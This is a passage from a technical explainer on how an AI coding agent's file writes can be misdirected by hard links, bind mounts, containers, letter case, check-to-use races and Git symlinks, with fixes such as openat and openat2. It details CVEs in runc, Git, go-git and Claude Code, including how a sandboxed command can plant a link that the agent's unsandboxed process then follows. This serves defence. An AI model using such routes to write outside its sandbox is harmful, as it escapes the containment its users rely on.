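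Version 1.21.0 fixed the fault. ONNX's *External Data Security* explains that the library now reads the link count from the opened file and refuses the file if another hard link exists. In the documentation for onnx-ir, a related library with the same rule, ONNX calls the test best-effort because somebody can add a link after the check and some file systems don't report accurate counts. The rule also applies to legitimate links. Once a model file has a second link, the original stops loading too, until somebody removes the extra name. A tool that merged two identical weight files with hard links to save space would make both unloadable.

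There is better evidence that the repair works for reading than for writing. ONNX's documentation lists tests in which loading a hard link fails, but its tests for saving cover only symlinks and absolute paths. The project also skips the link tests on Windows. The advisory for NLTK's hard-link fault, which is filed under MITRE's class for Unix symlinks, recommends comparing inodes as well as paths and pairing every symlink test with a hard-link test. Adding the hard-link test takes little extra work, since the two tests differ only in the command that creates the link.

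### Bind mounts and containers

A bind mount attaches an existing directory or file at a second path. An administrator might attach /srv/datasets at /home/ana/project/data so that the project can use a shared collection. If the agent then edits data/prices.csv, it changes the shared copy. realpath returns /home/ana/project/data/prices.csv, since there is no symlink in the path. The link count doesn't reveal the mount either. It is still 1, because the file has only one directory entry.

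The device and inode numbers are the same through both paths, so a program can compare them to check whether two given paths lead to the same file. If it has only one path, it needs the mount identifier, a number that Linux assigns to each mount and that the statx call has returned since Linux 5.8. If the file and the top directory of the workspace have different mount identifiers, the path has crossed into another mount. The program can then look up the file's mount identifier in /proc/self/mountinfo, which lists where each mount is attached and which directory of the underlying file system it shows. It should save that information with the change record, because Linux can reuse the identifier for a new mount after the old one is removed.

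macOS has a comparable feature called a firmlink, which joins the system's disk volume to the one with the user's data. Through it, /Users/ana and /System/Volumes/Data/Users/ana lead to the same directory.

Mounts become more confusing when the agent and the reader have different ones. On Linux, a process's set of mounts is its mount namespace, and each container has its own. To give a container access to files on the host (the machine it runs on), container software usually bind-mounts a host directory into it. People often call such a directory a volume.

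Suppose Ana runs the agent in a container. Her project, /home/ana/project, appears there as /workspace. She has also attached /home/ana/shared/config at /workspace/config, so that several agents can use the same settings. Inside the container, this second mount covers the project's own config directory. The agent reports "updated /workspace/config/settings.ini", and that path leads to different places depending on who follows it:

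| Who follows the path | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| The agent, in the container | /home/ana/shared/config/settings.ini, which has changed |
| A program on the host that looks up the same text | nowhere, because the host has no /workspace |
| Ana, who reads /workspace as her project directory | /home/ana/project/config/settings.ini, which has not changed |

Ana's mistake is the hardest to notice. She makes a reasonable translation, finds a real file with the right name, and sees that its contents haven't changed. She might conclude that the agent failed to save its work.

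A report that names a path outside the volumes can seem to describe a change to Ana's computer when only the container has changed. If the agent reports a change to /etc/profile, it has changed the container's own copy and left the file at that path on her computer untouched. The container's copy normally sits in an overlay file system (a layer that collects changes above a read-only image) and disappears when Ana deletes the container.

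The software that starts the container can prevent most of this confusion by saving the list of directories it attached and using it to print host paths in the summary. It can convert each path using the deepest mount that covers it, which for Ana's file is /workspace/config, not /workspace. A recorder running on the host can add the identifier of the process's mount namespace to each entry, so that readers don't mistake a container path for a host path. Device and inode numbers also help on a Linux host, where they are normally the same for a bind-mounted file inside and outside the container. On a Mac, Docker runs containers in a Linux virtual machine, so the numbers may not match the ones macOS reports.

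A list of mounts saved when the session begins leaves out any added later. On many Linux systems, an ordinary user's process can create a private namespace and add its own mounts. These vanish when the last process in the namespace ends, so a program that looks up the path afterwards will find a different file or none. The mount identifier therefore has to be recorded at the time of the write.

### Redirected mounts and writes in runc

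Container software can mount or write to the wrong file. In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three such flaws in runc, the program that Docker and many other tools use to start containers. All three involve /proc, a virtual file system whose files represent kernel data and settings. Writing to some of these files changes how the whole machine behaves, so runc tries to keep containers away from those files.

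runc can hide a file by masking it, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025) explains as placing a mount on top of the file. For this, runc used the container's /dev/null, a device that is always empty. If an attacker had replaced /dev/null with a symlink to a file in /proc, runc followed the link and mounted that file instead, with write access. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025), runc didn't sufficiently verify that it was mounting a real /dev/null inode. If /dev/null was missing, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive file uncovered.

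CVE-2025-52565 was nearly the same fault in the mount that provides the container's console. In both cases, the redirected mount could give a container write access to kernel settings, which it could use to take over or crash the host.

When runc starts a container, it writes a security label to a file in /proc to tell the kernel which restrictions to apply. CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect that write to a different /proc file. In the mildest version, the write had no effect, so the container started without its proper restrictions. In a worse version, the label went to a file where it could do damage. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52881* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that the attack needed a second container running at the same time with shared mounts, and that it could use symlinks or, in theory, bind mounts.

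runc already had a check for this, left over from a similar flaw in 2019. It tested whether the label was going to a real /proc file, and the wrong file was also a real /proc file. This is much like comparing two files' device numbers and ignoring their inode numbers. The check established which file system would receive the write, but the label had to go to one particular file in it.

The repair took more than 20 patches and extensive changes to runc and to a library it uses to handle paths. The developers didn't separate the patches by flaw, because many patches helped with more than one. They also checked every write operation in runc and found no other problems. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 contain the fixes. Sarai also warned the developers of other container programs, two of which, youki and crun, appeared to have similar flaws.

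The stricter handling caused two problems. First, runc now relied more on openat2, a Linux call that can restrict where a path leads while the kernel resolves it. The call can fail if another process renames or mounts something at the same moment, and on busy systems 32 attempts were not always enough. In a test designed to cause as many collisions as possible, Sarai put the worst failure rate at about 3%, and the released versions keep trying for longer. Second, the patches stopped runc from mounting onto a symlink with a missing target. A survey of public container images suggested that almost nobody did this, but more than one vendor complained, and the release allowed it again. The path-checking algorithm for new files in the previous section also refuses such links, so its users can expect occasional similar complaints.

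The attacks depended on starting containers with custom mount settings, which an untrusted image or Dockerfile (the instructions for building an image) can include. An agent could start such a container in the ordinary course of building a stranger's repository. To protect against the two mount flaws, Sarai recommends user namespaces that don't give the container the host's administrator account, and suggests running runc itself without administrator rights to guard against the redirected write.

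Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, had an earlier flaw of a similar kind. It lets a user attach part of a volume to a container, and before a fix in 2021, such a user could swap in a symlink and reach files outside the volume, including files on the host (CVE-2021-25741).

### Letter case and Unicode

By default, macOS and Windows ignore letter case when they look up a file, although they store the original spelling. README.md and Readme.md therefore lead to the same file. Linux normally treats them as two files. But a Mac can have a case-sensitive disk, and Linux's ext4 file system can ignore case in selected directories, so a program can't tell from the operating system alone whether two spellings lead to the same file. It can look up both spellings and compare the device and inode numbers.

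Suppose an agent on a Mac writes Readme.md in place in a project that already has a README.md. The agent overwrites the existing file, which keeps its original name. A summary that reads "created Readme.md" is then wrong about both the creation and the name. Creating new files with O_CREAT and O_EXCL, as in the previous section, prevents this because the call fails when the file already exists under any spelling.

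If a permission check compares paths by exact text, a difference in letter case can make a containment check refuse a valid path or let a protected file past a deny rule. ONNX lists the first error as a known limitation of its own check and accepts it because it blocks a file instead of exposing one. Commey gives an example of the second: on a case-insensitive disk, a rule that protects .env, a file that often contains passwords, must also cover .ENV.

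Detecting a second name that differs only in letter case also requires the stored spelling. On macOS, the system's realpath function returns this spelling for every part of the path that exists, so .ENV becomes .env. The versions built into programming languages may not. Python's os.path.realpath and Node's ordinary fs.realpath keep the letters the caller typed, while Node's fs.realpath.native uses the system's function. A program can also find the stored spelling by listing the directory and finding the entry with the file's inode number.

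A new file has no stored spelling yet, and other programs will later open it under whatever spelling they use, so Commey's prototype ignores case when it applies its rules. For example, if an agent creates .VSCODE/tasks.json on a Mac, the editor that looks for .vscode/tasks.json will find that file and use it as its task list.

Git had a serious fault of this type, CVE-2014-9390, which its developers fixed in December 2014. Git checks that a downloaded repository doesn't write into .git, the directory that contains its settings, but the check missed .GIT. It also missed git~1, a short alternative name that Windows can generate, and versions of .git with an invisible character that the Mac file system of the time ignored. All of these names led to the real .git directory, so a hostile repository could replace the settings and make Git run commands.

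Accented letters cause a similar problem because Unicode, the standard for encoding text, often allows two encodings of the same letter. For example, é can be a single character or a plain e followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, and Unicode normalisation converts them to the same form. Apple's current file system treats both forms of a name as the same, so on a Mac a deny rule written in one form has to match a path written in the other.

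Most Linux file systems compare names byte by byte, so they treat two Unicode forms of the same name as different names. One directory can then contain two files that both appear as résumé.txt, and a report that prints only this name doesn't identify which one the agent changed. A program can find such pairs by normalising all the names in the directory and looking for duplicates, and can then print the inode number or the character codes beside the name.

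## Directories swapped between the check and the write

The kernel looks up the path during the containment check and again during the write. If another program replaces a directory on the path between the two lookups, the check approves one file and the write changes another, even though the text of the path is the same. Security papers usually call this check-to-use race TOCTOU or TOCTTOU, for "time of check to time of use". Even a careful check like the resolve_inside algorithm has this weakness if the program then uses the returned path text to open the file.

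Suppose Ana's agent is going to update reports/june.txt. A build it started earlier is still running, and the build's last step replaces the reports directory with a symlink to /home/ana/shared/reports, where another team keeps its own june.txt.

| Step | What happens | Where project/reports/june.txt leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's software resolves the path, finds no symlinks and approves it | the project's june.txt |
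| 2 | The build renames reports to reports-old and creates a symlink called reports | the other team's june.txt |
| 3 | The software opens the approved path, and the kernel follows the new link | the other team's june.txt |
| 4 | The software prints "updated reports/june.txt" | the other team's june.txt |

The path realpath returns contains no symlinks when realpath runs, but another process can later replace any directory on it with a symlink. Programmers often overlook this and treat the path as safe. A misdirected write can also be hard to find afterwards, because if the build later put the original directory back, Ana would open reports/june.txt and find neither the new text nor a link.

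### O_NOFOLLOW and second checks

Opening the file with O_NOFOLLOW, a common precaution, would not have helped here. That option makes the call fail if the last component of the path is a symlink, but the last component here, june.txt, is an ordinary file in the other team's directory. The symlink is the component before it.

*Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) includes two old examples, and O_NOFOLLOW helps in only the first. A mail server checks that a user's mailbox is not a symlink and then opens it to add a message. If somebody replaces the mailbox with a symlink after the check, O_NOFOLLOW stops the write. In the second example, a cleanup program checks that a directory under /tmp is real and then deletes old files in it. If somebody replaces that directory with a symlink after the check, the program deletes files in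 the directory the symlink points to. Testing the last component of the path doesn't prevent this, because the symlink is earlier in the path.

Checking the path again just before the write leaves less time for a swap, but a directory can still be swapped between that check and the open. A check after the open can also miss the swap, because the original directory may be back in place by then.

A better method is to compare the opened file's device and inode numbers with those recorded during the check. This works well for reading but is less useful for writing, because a new file has no inode number to record beforehand, and an open that creates or empties a file does so before the program can compare anything.

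### Repeated checks as a defence

In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996), Bishop and Dilger explained the fault by comparing file names to pointers. A path is an indirect pointer because it reaches the file through directories that can change, while a file descriptor points directly to the file and no other process can redirect it. Two calls on the same file are therefore at risk if either uses a path, unless the first opens the path and the second uses the resulting descriptor. The risk matters only if someone untrusted can change part of the path between the calls.

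Bishop and Dilger wrote a simple scanner for such pairs of calls and ran it on the mail server sendmail. It reported 24 possible races, of which 5 were real. The most serious let a user change the permissions on another user's file and then read it. Sendmail's developers fixed it by changing the permissions through a file descriptor instead of a path.

Some programs couldn't easily make that change. A privileged program that works for an ordinary user may need to check whether that user could open a file, and the traditional Unix call for this, `access`, takes a path. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no fixed sequence of checks and opens is safe if an attacker can win every race. The attacker makes the name point to a permitted file before each check and to a forbidden file afterwards. Every check then examines the permitted file and every other call reaches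 the same forbidden file, so the program detects no inconsistency. The proof assumes that no single call both checks a file and returns a descriptor for it.

Dean and Hu's defence requires an attacker to win many races. After the first check and open, the program repeats both *k* more times and confirms that every open reached the same inode. The attacker has to switch the file in each of the 2*k* + 1 gaps between calls. If each switch succeeds independently with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability *p*^(2*k*+1).

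In Dean and Hu's tests without repetition, the attack succeeded once in 1.5 million attempts on a single-processor Linux machine, but 117,573 times in a million on a two-processor Solaris machine. The Solaris figure is more relevant now because almost every computer has several processor cores. Dean and Hu recommended a *k* of 7, which means 15 races. Even at the Solaris rate, the formula then gives the attack a roughly 1 in 90 trillion chance of success.

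Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated the defence a year later. Their attack, described in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, a paper whose title copies Dean and Hu's, succeeded at the recommended setting in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 of 100 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. They also succeeded against more than 100 repetitions and against a version that varied the order of the calls. Hu later wrote that they had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme. If the 15 races were independent, a 92% success rate would mean the attacker won each one more than 99% of the time. The formula was correct, but *p* was close to 1.

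The defense failed partly because each repetition looked up the whole path again, and a long path gives an attacker more time. Tsafrir and colleagues therefore repeated the checks on one component before moving to the next. For the path a/b/c with two rounds, their program looks up a, a, b, b, c, c instead of a, b, c, a, b, c. They tested this against an opponent that always knew what the program was doing. They estimated that a successful attack against nine rounds would take between tens and millions of years.

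That estimate comes from measurements, so an unforeseen attack could change it, as happened to Dean and Hu. The published code also opens files only for reading, so an agent's editing tool could not use it unchanged. But the better solution available to agents also relies on going through the path one component at a time.

### A sandboxed command and an unsandboxed writer

An agent can leave a much longer gap between the check and the write than the programs in these experiments. It may inspect a file with one tool, spend a minute on other work and then edit the file with another tool. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of such races in agents, and it used a benchmark of 66 realistic user tasks. It tested rewording the user's request, monitoring whether the checked state had changed, and combining tools so that less could happen between a check and the action that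 relied on it. Together these reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%.

Two-thirds of the problem therefore remained. The benchmark also covers changes to other external data, such as web service responses, so these percentages don't show how often directories change between an agent's check and its write.

There is little other research on such races in agents. A survey of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists only one other paper on them, which is about agents that operate web browsers.

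Bishop and Dilger held that the race matters only if someone untrusted can change the path. In 1996 that person was usually another user of a shared machine. Ana may be the only user of her laptop, but her agent runs programs she has no reason to trust. A typical agent runs these programs in a sandbox that lets them write only in the workspace, while its own process runs outside the sandbox and can write anywhere Ana can. A sandboxed program can therefore change names in the workspace that the agent's own process later uses.

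Bishop and Dilger proposed testing a path by checking who owns each directory on it and who else may write there. That test would not detect the problem on Ana's laptop. The sandboxed command and the agent's own process both run under her account, so every directory would appear to be controlled by a trusted user.

In CVE-2026-39861, the clearest example of this two-process form, a sandboxed command could leave a link that Claude Code's main process would then follow. Anthropic's description, which GitLab reproduces, doesn't mention a narrow interval between a check and a write. The link could already be there when Claude Code began its write, so resolving the path at that point and asking the user would have stopped it. NIST classifies the flaw as path traversal and symlink following, not as a check-to-use race, so a search for races alone would miss it.

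Claude Code version 2.1.251, from August 2026, fixed a race condition in the Read, Write and Edit tools, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*. If something in the working directory was replaced with a symlink after the permission check, the tools could follow the link and read or write outside the approved location. The same release changed how Claude Code creates and reads back the files that hold a command's output, so that a sandboxed command can't redirect or replace them. The changelog entries contain no evidence that anyone exploited the earlier behavior.

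A developer could fix this kind of fault by preventing sandboxed commands from creating links that lead outside the sandbox, or by stopping the process that writes the file from following those links. The second fix is more useful because it also covers links that come from a repository or from a program outside the sandbox.

Commey's prototype also prevents the programs it starts from creating further processes, so none of their code is still running when the prototype handles a later request. Under this rule, Ana's unfinished build could not have changed the directory. But the rule blocks build tools that need to start a compiler, so it is too strict for many projects.

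### Opening each directory from the last

The solution is to stop using the full path after the check. Unix-like systems have a call named openat, which looks up a name starting from a directory that the program already has open. With it, an agent's editing tool can save reports/june.txt as follows:

1. When the session starts, before running any of the project's commands, open the workspace directory and keep its descriptor.
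2. Resolve and check the requested path as usual. This follows any links the project legitimately uses and gives a resolved path without links, here reports/june.txt.
3. Starting from the workspace descriptor, open reports with openat and the options O_DIRECTORY and O_NOFOLLOW. The call fails if reports is now a symlink. If the path has more directories, open each one from the descriptor of the last in the same way.
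4. In the last directory, create a temporary file with openat, O_CREAT and O_EXCL, and write the new text to it.
5. Rename the temporary file to june.txt with renameat, giving the directory's descriptor for both names.

O_NOFOLLOW is sufficient here because each call looks up only one component, which is therefore the last. The call tests for a link and returns a descriptor in a single operation, so Dean and Hu's proof doesn't apply. Step 2 has already followed the symlinks that pnpm or Capistrano create, so the program refuses only links that have appeared on the resolved path since then.

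If Ana's build replaces reports before step 3, the call fails and the agent can start again. If the swap comes after step 3, the descriptor still refers to the original directory, now named reports-old, and the new text goes there. The other team's file is safe in both cases, but in the second the summary would be wrong, because reports/june.txt now leads to the other team's copy. The program could detect this by comparing device and inode numbers after the write, then warn Ana that the directory changed during the edit.

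The descriptor also keeps pointing to the directory if somebody moves it out of the workspace. A properly sandboxed command can't move it out, but another program running under Ana's account can. Commey's guarantee similarly depends on nothing outside the system changing the workspace during a request.

The last step has a smaller weakness: it refers to the temporary file by name, so another process with access to the directory could replace that file before the rename. june.txt would then have the wrong contents, but the rename would not write through a link to a file elsewhere. The comparison after the write would detect this too.

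An agent should also use the verified parent's descriptor for other operations, such as deleting a file with unlinkat or creating a directory with mkdirat. Any operation that uses the full path instead is exposed to the same race.

### openat2 and its flags

The openat2 call that runc relies on can apply such restrictions to a whole path at once. It has been in Linux since version 5.6, and the program chooses the restrictions with flags, which the Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes:

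| Flag | Effect during the lookup |
|---|---|
| RESOLVE_BENEATH | Fails if any step leaves the starting directory, and refuses absolute paths and absolute symlinks |
| RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | Treats the starting directory as the root, so an absolute symlink leads to a place inside it |
| RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS | Refuses a symlink anywhere in the path |
| RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS | Refuses special links, found mostly in /proc, that can lead straight to a process's open files |
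| RESOLVE_NO_XDEV | Refuses to cross into another mount, including a bind mount |
| RESOLVE_CACHED | Fails unless the kernel can complete the lookup from its cache, which helps some programs run faster |

RESOLVE_BENEATH keeps the file that the program opens inside the workspace's directory tree. But it allows relative symlinks that stay inside the tree, so a changed link could still redirect a write from one project file to another. The summary would then name the wrong file even though the write stayed inside the workspace. RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS is the better choice for an edit to a path that the program has already resolved. Adding RESOLVE_NO_XDEV blocks the bind mounts that realpath can't reveal, but it also blocks a data directory that Ana mounted on purpose.

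None of the flags detects a hard link. openat2 also can't rename files, so a program that saves by renaming should use it to open the parent directory and then continue with steps 4 and 5.

With RESOLVE_BENEATH or RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, the call can return a temporary error if the path contains ".." and the kernel can't be certain that the path stayed inside the directory. The program may try again. A resolved path avoids this error because it contains no "..".

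Portability is a greater problem. The openat2 call exists only on Linux, and according to the manual's February 2026 edition, the standard C library had no function for it. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent of RESOLVE_BENEATH, which replaced an earlier option that a bug had made insecure. On macOS, Commey's prototype goes through the path with openat. If openat2 is missing, a program should do the same and not fall back to an ordinary open.

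### Go's os.Root and libpathrs

Go's standard library provides most of this. Go 1.24 introduced os.Root, which represents an open directory and offers operations on the files below it. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, explains that os.Root follows symlinks that stay inside the directory but refuses any that lead out. As with RESOLVE_BENEATH, a report can therefore still name one project file when a symlink sent the write to another.

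The protection also depends on the platform:

| Platform | How os.Root works | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, macOS and other Unix systems | Opens files relative to directory descriptors | Bind mounts, and races in a few operations that change file details |
| Windows | Keeps the directory open, which prevents anyone from renaming or deleting it | No specific gap documented |
| WASI, an interface for WebAssembly programs | Relies on the system that runs the program | Anything that system's own sandbox misses |
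| JavaScript (GOOS=js) | Uses Node.js's file functions, which take paths | Check-to-use races, which can lead outside the directory |
| Plan 9 | Cleans the path as text, since the system has no symlinks | A directory that somebody moves |

Even on Linux, os.Root's Chmod operation, which changes a file's permissions, needed a fix. It checked for a symlink, then made a Linux call with an option set not to follow one. According to OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026), the call silently ignored that option, so a link that appeared during the operation could redirect the change outside the directory. NIST's *CVE-2026-32282* (2026) lists Go 1.25.9 and 1.26.2 as the fixed versions. The Go project's source comments still warn of a lesser race in Chmod and two similar operations, in which they may change a link instead of its target.

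The Go project's *Vulnerability Report* (July 2026) describes a second flaw, which did not require a race. If a path ended in a slash and its last component was a symlink, os.Root followed the link even when it led outside the root directory. Go versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 fixed this. Go normally compiles the standard library into each program, so an agent tool built with an older version keeps both flaws until its developers rebuild it with a fixed one.

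libpathrs is a library for the same job on Linux, written in Rust and usable from C and other languages. It returns a handle to the file instead of a path. An older Go library, *filepath-securejoin*, shows why this matters. Its original function returned a checked path as text, following code from several container programs. Its developers now call that design "fundamentally unsafe" against anyone who can change the path before the caller uses it, and recommend either their newer functions or libpathrs.

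Many agent tools, including the MCP Filesystem server, are written in JavaScript or TypeScript and run on Node.js. Neil points out that Node's file functions don't include openat, so these tools can't on their own open a directory relative to one that is already open. Their developers can add a native module or pass file operations to a small helper program in a language that supports openat. Otherwise, the tool can only check the path again and compare inode numbers, which leaves a short gap before each write.

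## Git: how repositories carry links, and what a diff does not show

Many people check an agent's work with git diff, which compares the files on disk with the versions stored by Git, the version-control program. A diff is better evidence than the agent's own summary because Git reads the files itself. But the diff covers only tracked files, meaning those added to the repository, and Git doesn't follow a symlink to its target. A write through a link can therefore appear in the diff under a different name, or not at all.

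### How Git stores a link

For each tracked file, Git stores a path, a mode and a blob, an object containing the file's contents. The mode is 100644 for an ordinary file, 100755 for an executable one and 120000 for a symlink. Git treats a symlink much like a text file whose content is the link's target (Pearce, 2007, *Re: Symbolic link documentation*). In Ana's project, notes.txt has mode 120000 and its blob contains "config/settings.ini".

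When somebody clones the repository, Git creates a symlink on their disk with that text as its target. Git doesn't require the target to exist or to be inside the repository, so a link to /home/ana/shared may work on Ana's computer but be broken on her colleague's. Git has no mode for hard links, so two hard-linked files become separate files in a clone.

Some file systems don't support symlinks, so Git has a setting called core.symlinks. When it is false, Git checks out each link as a small plain file containing the link text, according to Sixt's (2007) documentation. A developer on the Git mailing list described the setting as a hint that Git sets for its own use when it creates the repository, and that users aren't meant to change.

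An agent can easily damage a link in such a checkout. If it finds a path in notes.txt where it expected meeting notes, it may replace the path with the notes and accurately report "Updated notes.txt". But Git keeps the link's mode when somebody commits the edited file, as Git's commit message *Add core.symlinks to mark filesystems that do not support symbolic links* explains. A colleague on Linux would then receive a symlink whose target is the text of the notes. Whonix, a Linux distribution, warns its contributors about this mistake. To turn the link into a real file, the agent has to remove the old entry from Git's index, the list of tracked files, before adding the new one.

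### Where a write through a link appears

Suppose the agent writes in place through notes.txt, and the link leads to a different kind of file each time:

| Target of notes.txt | git status | git diff |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked file (config/settings.ini) | Lists config/settings.ini as modified | Shows the change under config/settings.ini |
| Ignored file (.env) | Nothing | Nothing |
| File inside .git (.git/config) | Doesn't list the file | Doesn't show the change |
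| File outside the repository (/home/ana/shared/defaults.ini) | Nothing | Nothing |

The name notes.txt appears in none of the results. Git looks for changes with lstat, which examines the link itself, and the link hasn't changed.

If the link's target is tracked, the diff is more informative than a summary that names notes.txt, because it shows the resolved path. For example, in a project where CLAUDE.md is a link to AGENTS.md, the diff shows the change under AGENTS.md. But a colleague who reads "updated notes.txt" and runs `git diff notes.txt` will see no output, because that command checks only the link, and she might conclude that the agent did nothing. Running the diff on the whole repository is safer.

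Projects usually tell Git to ignore build output, local settings and files containing passwords, so a change to an ignored file can matter a lot. `git status --ignored` lists these files whether or not they have changed. `git status` lists files that are neither tracked nor ignored, but the listing looks the same before and after an edit, and `git diff` leaves out their contents.

Besides settings and history, the .git directory contains hooks, which are programs that Git runs at set points, such as before a commit. A change in .git can affect what later Git commands do and print. Git allows a repository to contain a symlink that leads into .git. GitHub's *Securing Git* (2024) announced a warning about such links in version 2.45.1, but the Git project removed the warning in 2.45.2.

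Agent tools that use a Git library instead of Git itself can make this kind of write by mistake. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-71556* describes a fault in go-git, a Git library written in Go. It rejected any path that contained .git but did not check for existing symlinks. If s was a link to .git, a write to s/config changed .git/config. The fix makes go-git refuse a path if any link in it could lead outside the intended location. Chainguard's *CGA-25j3-j2m2-9pxp* lists 5.19.2 and 6.0.0-alpha.5 as the fixed versions.

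When the target is outside the repository, another repository may still show the change. If Ana kept her shared settings in their own repository, running git status there would list defaults.ini.

Git can also reveal a directory swap, such as when Ana's build replaced `reports` with a symlink. Git treats a tracked file as missing if a directory in its path has become a link. `git status` would therefore list `reports/june.txt` as deleted and both `reports` and `reports-old` as untracked, even though opening `reports/june.txt` would still show a file. These signs would disappear if the build later restored the directory.

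A diff is therefore adequate evidence of how tracked files differ from an earlier version, as long as the reader chooses the right version. Without further arguments, `git diff` compares the files on disk with the index, so it omits changes the agent has already staged or committed. Ana should note the current commit before the session and compare against it afterwards. She should also use `git ls-files -v` to check that nobody has told Git to assume certain files are unchanged, as some people do for local settings. The command marks those files with a lowercase letter.

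Even if the diff is empty, the agent may have changed any file in the last three rows of the table, or made a change and later reversed it. To rule this out, Ana would need a sandbox that blocked such writes or a system log that would have recorded them.

### Git's own mistakes with paths

Git creates and deletes many files during a checkout, including links from repositories that the user has no reason to trust. Git's 2007 commit message *read-tree -m -u* describes an early bug that involved no attacker. A project had a file called Makefile in both i386/boot and x86_64/boot, but on another branch, x86_64/boot was a symlink to i386/boot. When a user switched to that branch, Git emptied the old directory, created the link, and then tried to delete x86_64/boot/Makefile again. The path now led through the new link, so Git deleted i386/boot/Makefile. The fix was to check whether any directory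 in the path was a symlink.

Later faults had security consequences. Each depended on an assumption about a path that turned out to be false:

| Vulnerability | What Git assumed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-21300 | A directory that Git checked earlier is still a directory | 2.30.2 |
| CVE-2024-32002 | A submodule's path still leads to the directory Git created for it | 2.45.1 |
| CVE-2024-32020 | Nobody will change a stored file after a local clone | 2.45.1 |
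| CVE-2024-32021 | A file that was not a symlink when Git checked it is still not one when Git copies it | 2.45.1 |
| CVE-2025-48384 | Git reads back the same path that it wrote to its settings | 2.50.1 |
| CVE-2026-111760 | Git writes to the same path that it checked | 2.56.1 |

The developers also released fixes for several older series each time.

**CVE-2021-21300.** Git caches the results of its lstat calls so that it doesn't have to repeat them for every file. *A vulnerability in Git* (Edge, 2021) explains how this cache could become outdated. If two names in a repository differed only in letter case, a symlink could replace a directory on a disk that ignores case. Git normally checked out files in an order that made the outdated cache harmless, but filters such as Git LFS, an extension for large files, can delay some files and change that order. Git could then follow the link and write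 outside the repository.

The developers considered sorting the files or turning off the record for unordered checkouts, but both options would have slowed Git. Instead, Git now discards the record whenever it removes a directory. Git's *Sync with 2.29.3* lists two related changes that discard the record after Git runs another command and at the start of certain operations. Another fix that month stopped a forced checkout from deleting files through a symlinked directory, a mistake similar to the one from 2007.

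A submodule is a repository nested inside another, and a recursive clone downloads both. The Git project's announcement of its 2024 fixes (Schindelin, 2024) describes **CVE-2024-32002**, in which Git created a submodule's directory during such a clone and then replaced the directory's parent with a symlink whose name differed from the parent's only in case. The symlink led into `.git`, so the next stage of the clone could put a hook there, and Git would run it before the user had seen any of the code.

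The repair, Schindelin's *submodules* (2024), stops the clone from overwriting anything that already exists at the submodule's path. A second change, Schindelin's *submodule*, requires every part of that path to be a real directory. This also affects reviewers, because some submodule diffs now stop with an error if the path contains a link, as Prein pointed out in a patch proposed on Git's mailing list. A script that ignored the error could treat the missing output as meaning that nothing had changed.

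**CVE-2024-32020** and **CVE-2024-32021** both involve the hard links that Git makes when someone clones a repository from another directory on the same disk. These links are safe if one person owns both repositories, but if someone else owns the source, they can rewrite the shared files later. Git doesn't always check that the files' contents still match the recorded IDs.

The second fault was a check-to-use race during cloning. A 2022 fix already made Git refuse symlinks in the source's history directory, but Git checked for them and copied the files in separate steps. Somebody who put a symlink there between those steps could make Git hard-link an unrelated file into the new repository. Git now refuses by default to make this kind of clone from a repository that belongs to another user. After creating each hard link, it also compares the device number, inode number and other details with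 those of the file it checked, and stops if they differ.

GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* describes CVE-2025-48384, a flaw in how Git handled a submodule path ending in a carriage return, an invisible character used in line endings. Git wrote the path to its settings without quotation marks, dropped the character when it read the path back, and checked out the submodule at the shortened path. If that path was a symlink to the submodule's hooks directory, the checkout could install a program and run it. Git now puts quotation marks around such values, which preserves the character.

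INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48384* links to this flaw's entry in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Evidence that attackers have used the other flaws is weaker. Edge thought exploits of the 2021 flaw were uncommon and might not exist. CIRCL reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the newest flaw in its November 2026 assessment.

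**CVE-2026-111760** also involved a path that changed after a check. The Hacker News' *Git Patches Flaw That Lets Malicious Repositories Execute Code During Recursive Clones* (2026) explains that Git recorded too short a length for an extremely long path. The full path passed the safety check, but Git then wrote to a shortened one, and that write could replace a submodule's .git file with a symlink to an attacker's settings or hooks. Fixed versions reject such paths before they can be shortened. The flaw affects recursive clones, and CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans Git* (2026) reports that Git's developers believe it can't be exploited without the option for submodules.

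The last two faults matter to anyone who writes an agent's path check. If a tool checks a path, saves it in a settings file or message and later reads it back, the path's text may have changed. Checking the path again after reading it would catch the change.

Git 2.56.1 contains all these fixes. Users who need an older series can install 2.50.2, 2.51.3, or the release ending in .1 of any series from 2.52 to 2.55. Version 2.45.1 fixes the 2024 faults but not the two later ones. Linux distributions often add fixes to an older version without changing to the new number, so users of a distribution's package should check its security notices. Some desktop programs include their own copy of Git, and updating the system's copy doesn't update theirs. On 10 November 2026, The Hacker News found no Git for Windows release based on 2.56.1, and GitHub was still preparing updates for its Desktop and Copilot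 apps.

Turning off core.symlinks can reduce the risk until an update is available, and GitHub's *Git clone vulnerability announced* recommended this for the 2021 fault. However, a project that depends on links may then fail to build. Cloning untrusted repositories non-recursively is less disruptive and avoids the 2024, 2025 and 2026 submodule faults.

### Reviewing links before and after a session

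Before an agent starts, Ana can list the repository's tracked links by running these commands from its top directory:

```
git rev-parse HEAD                  # the commit to compare with later
git ls-files -s | grep '^120000'    # every tracked link
git cat-file blob OBJECT_ID         # the target of one link
```

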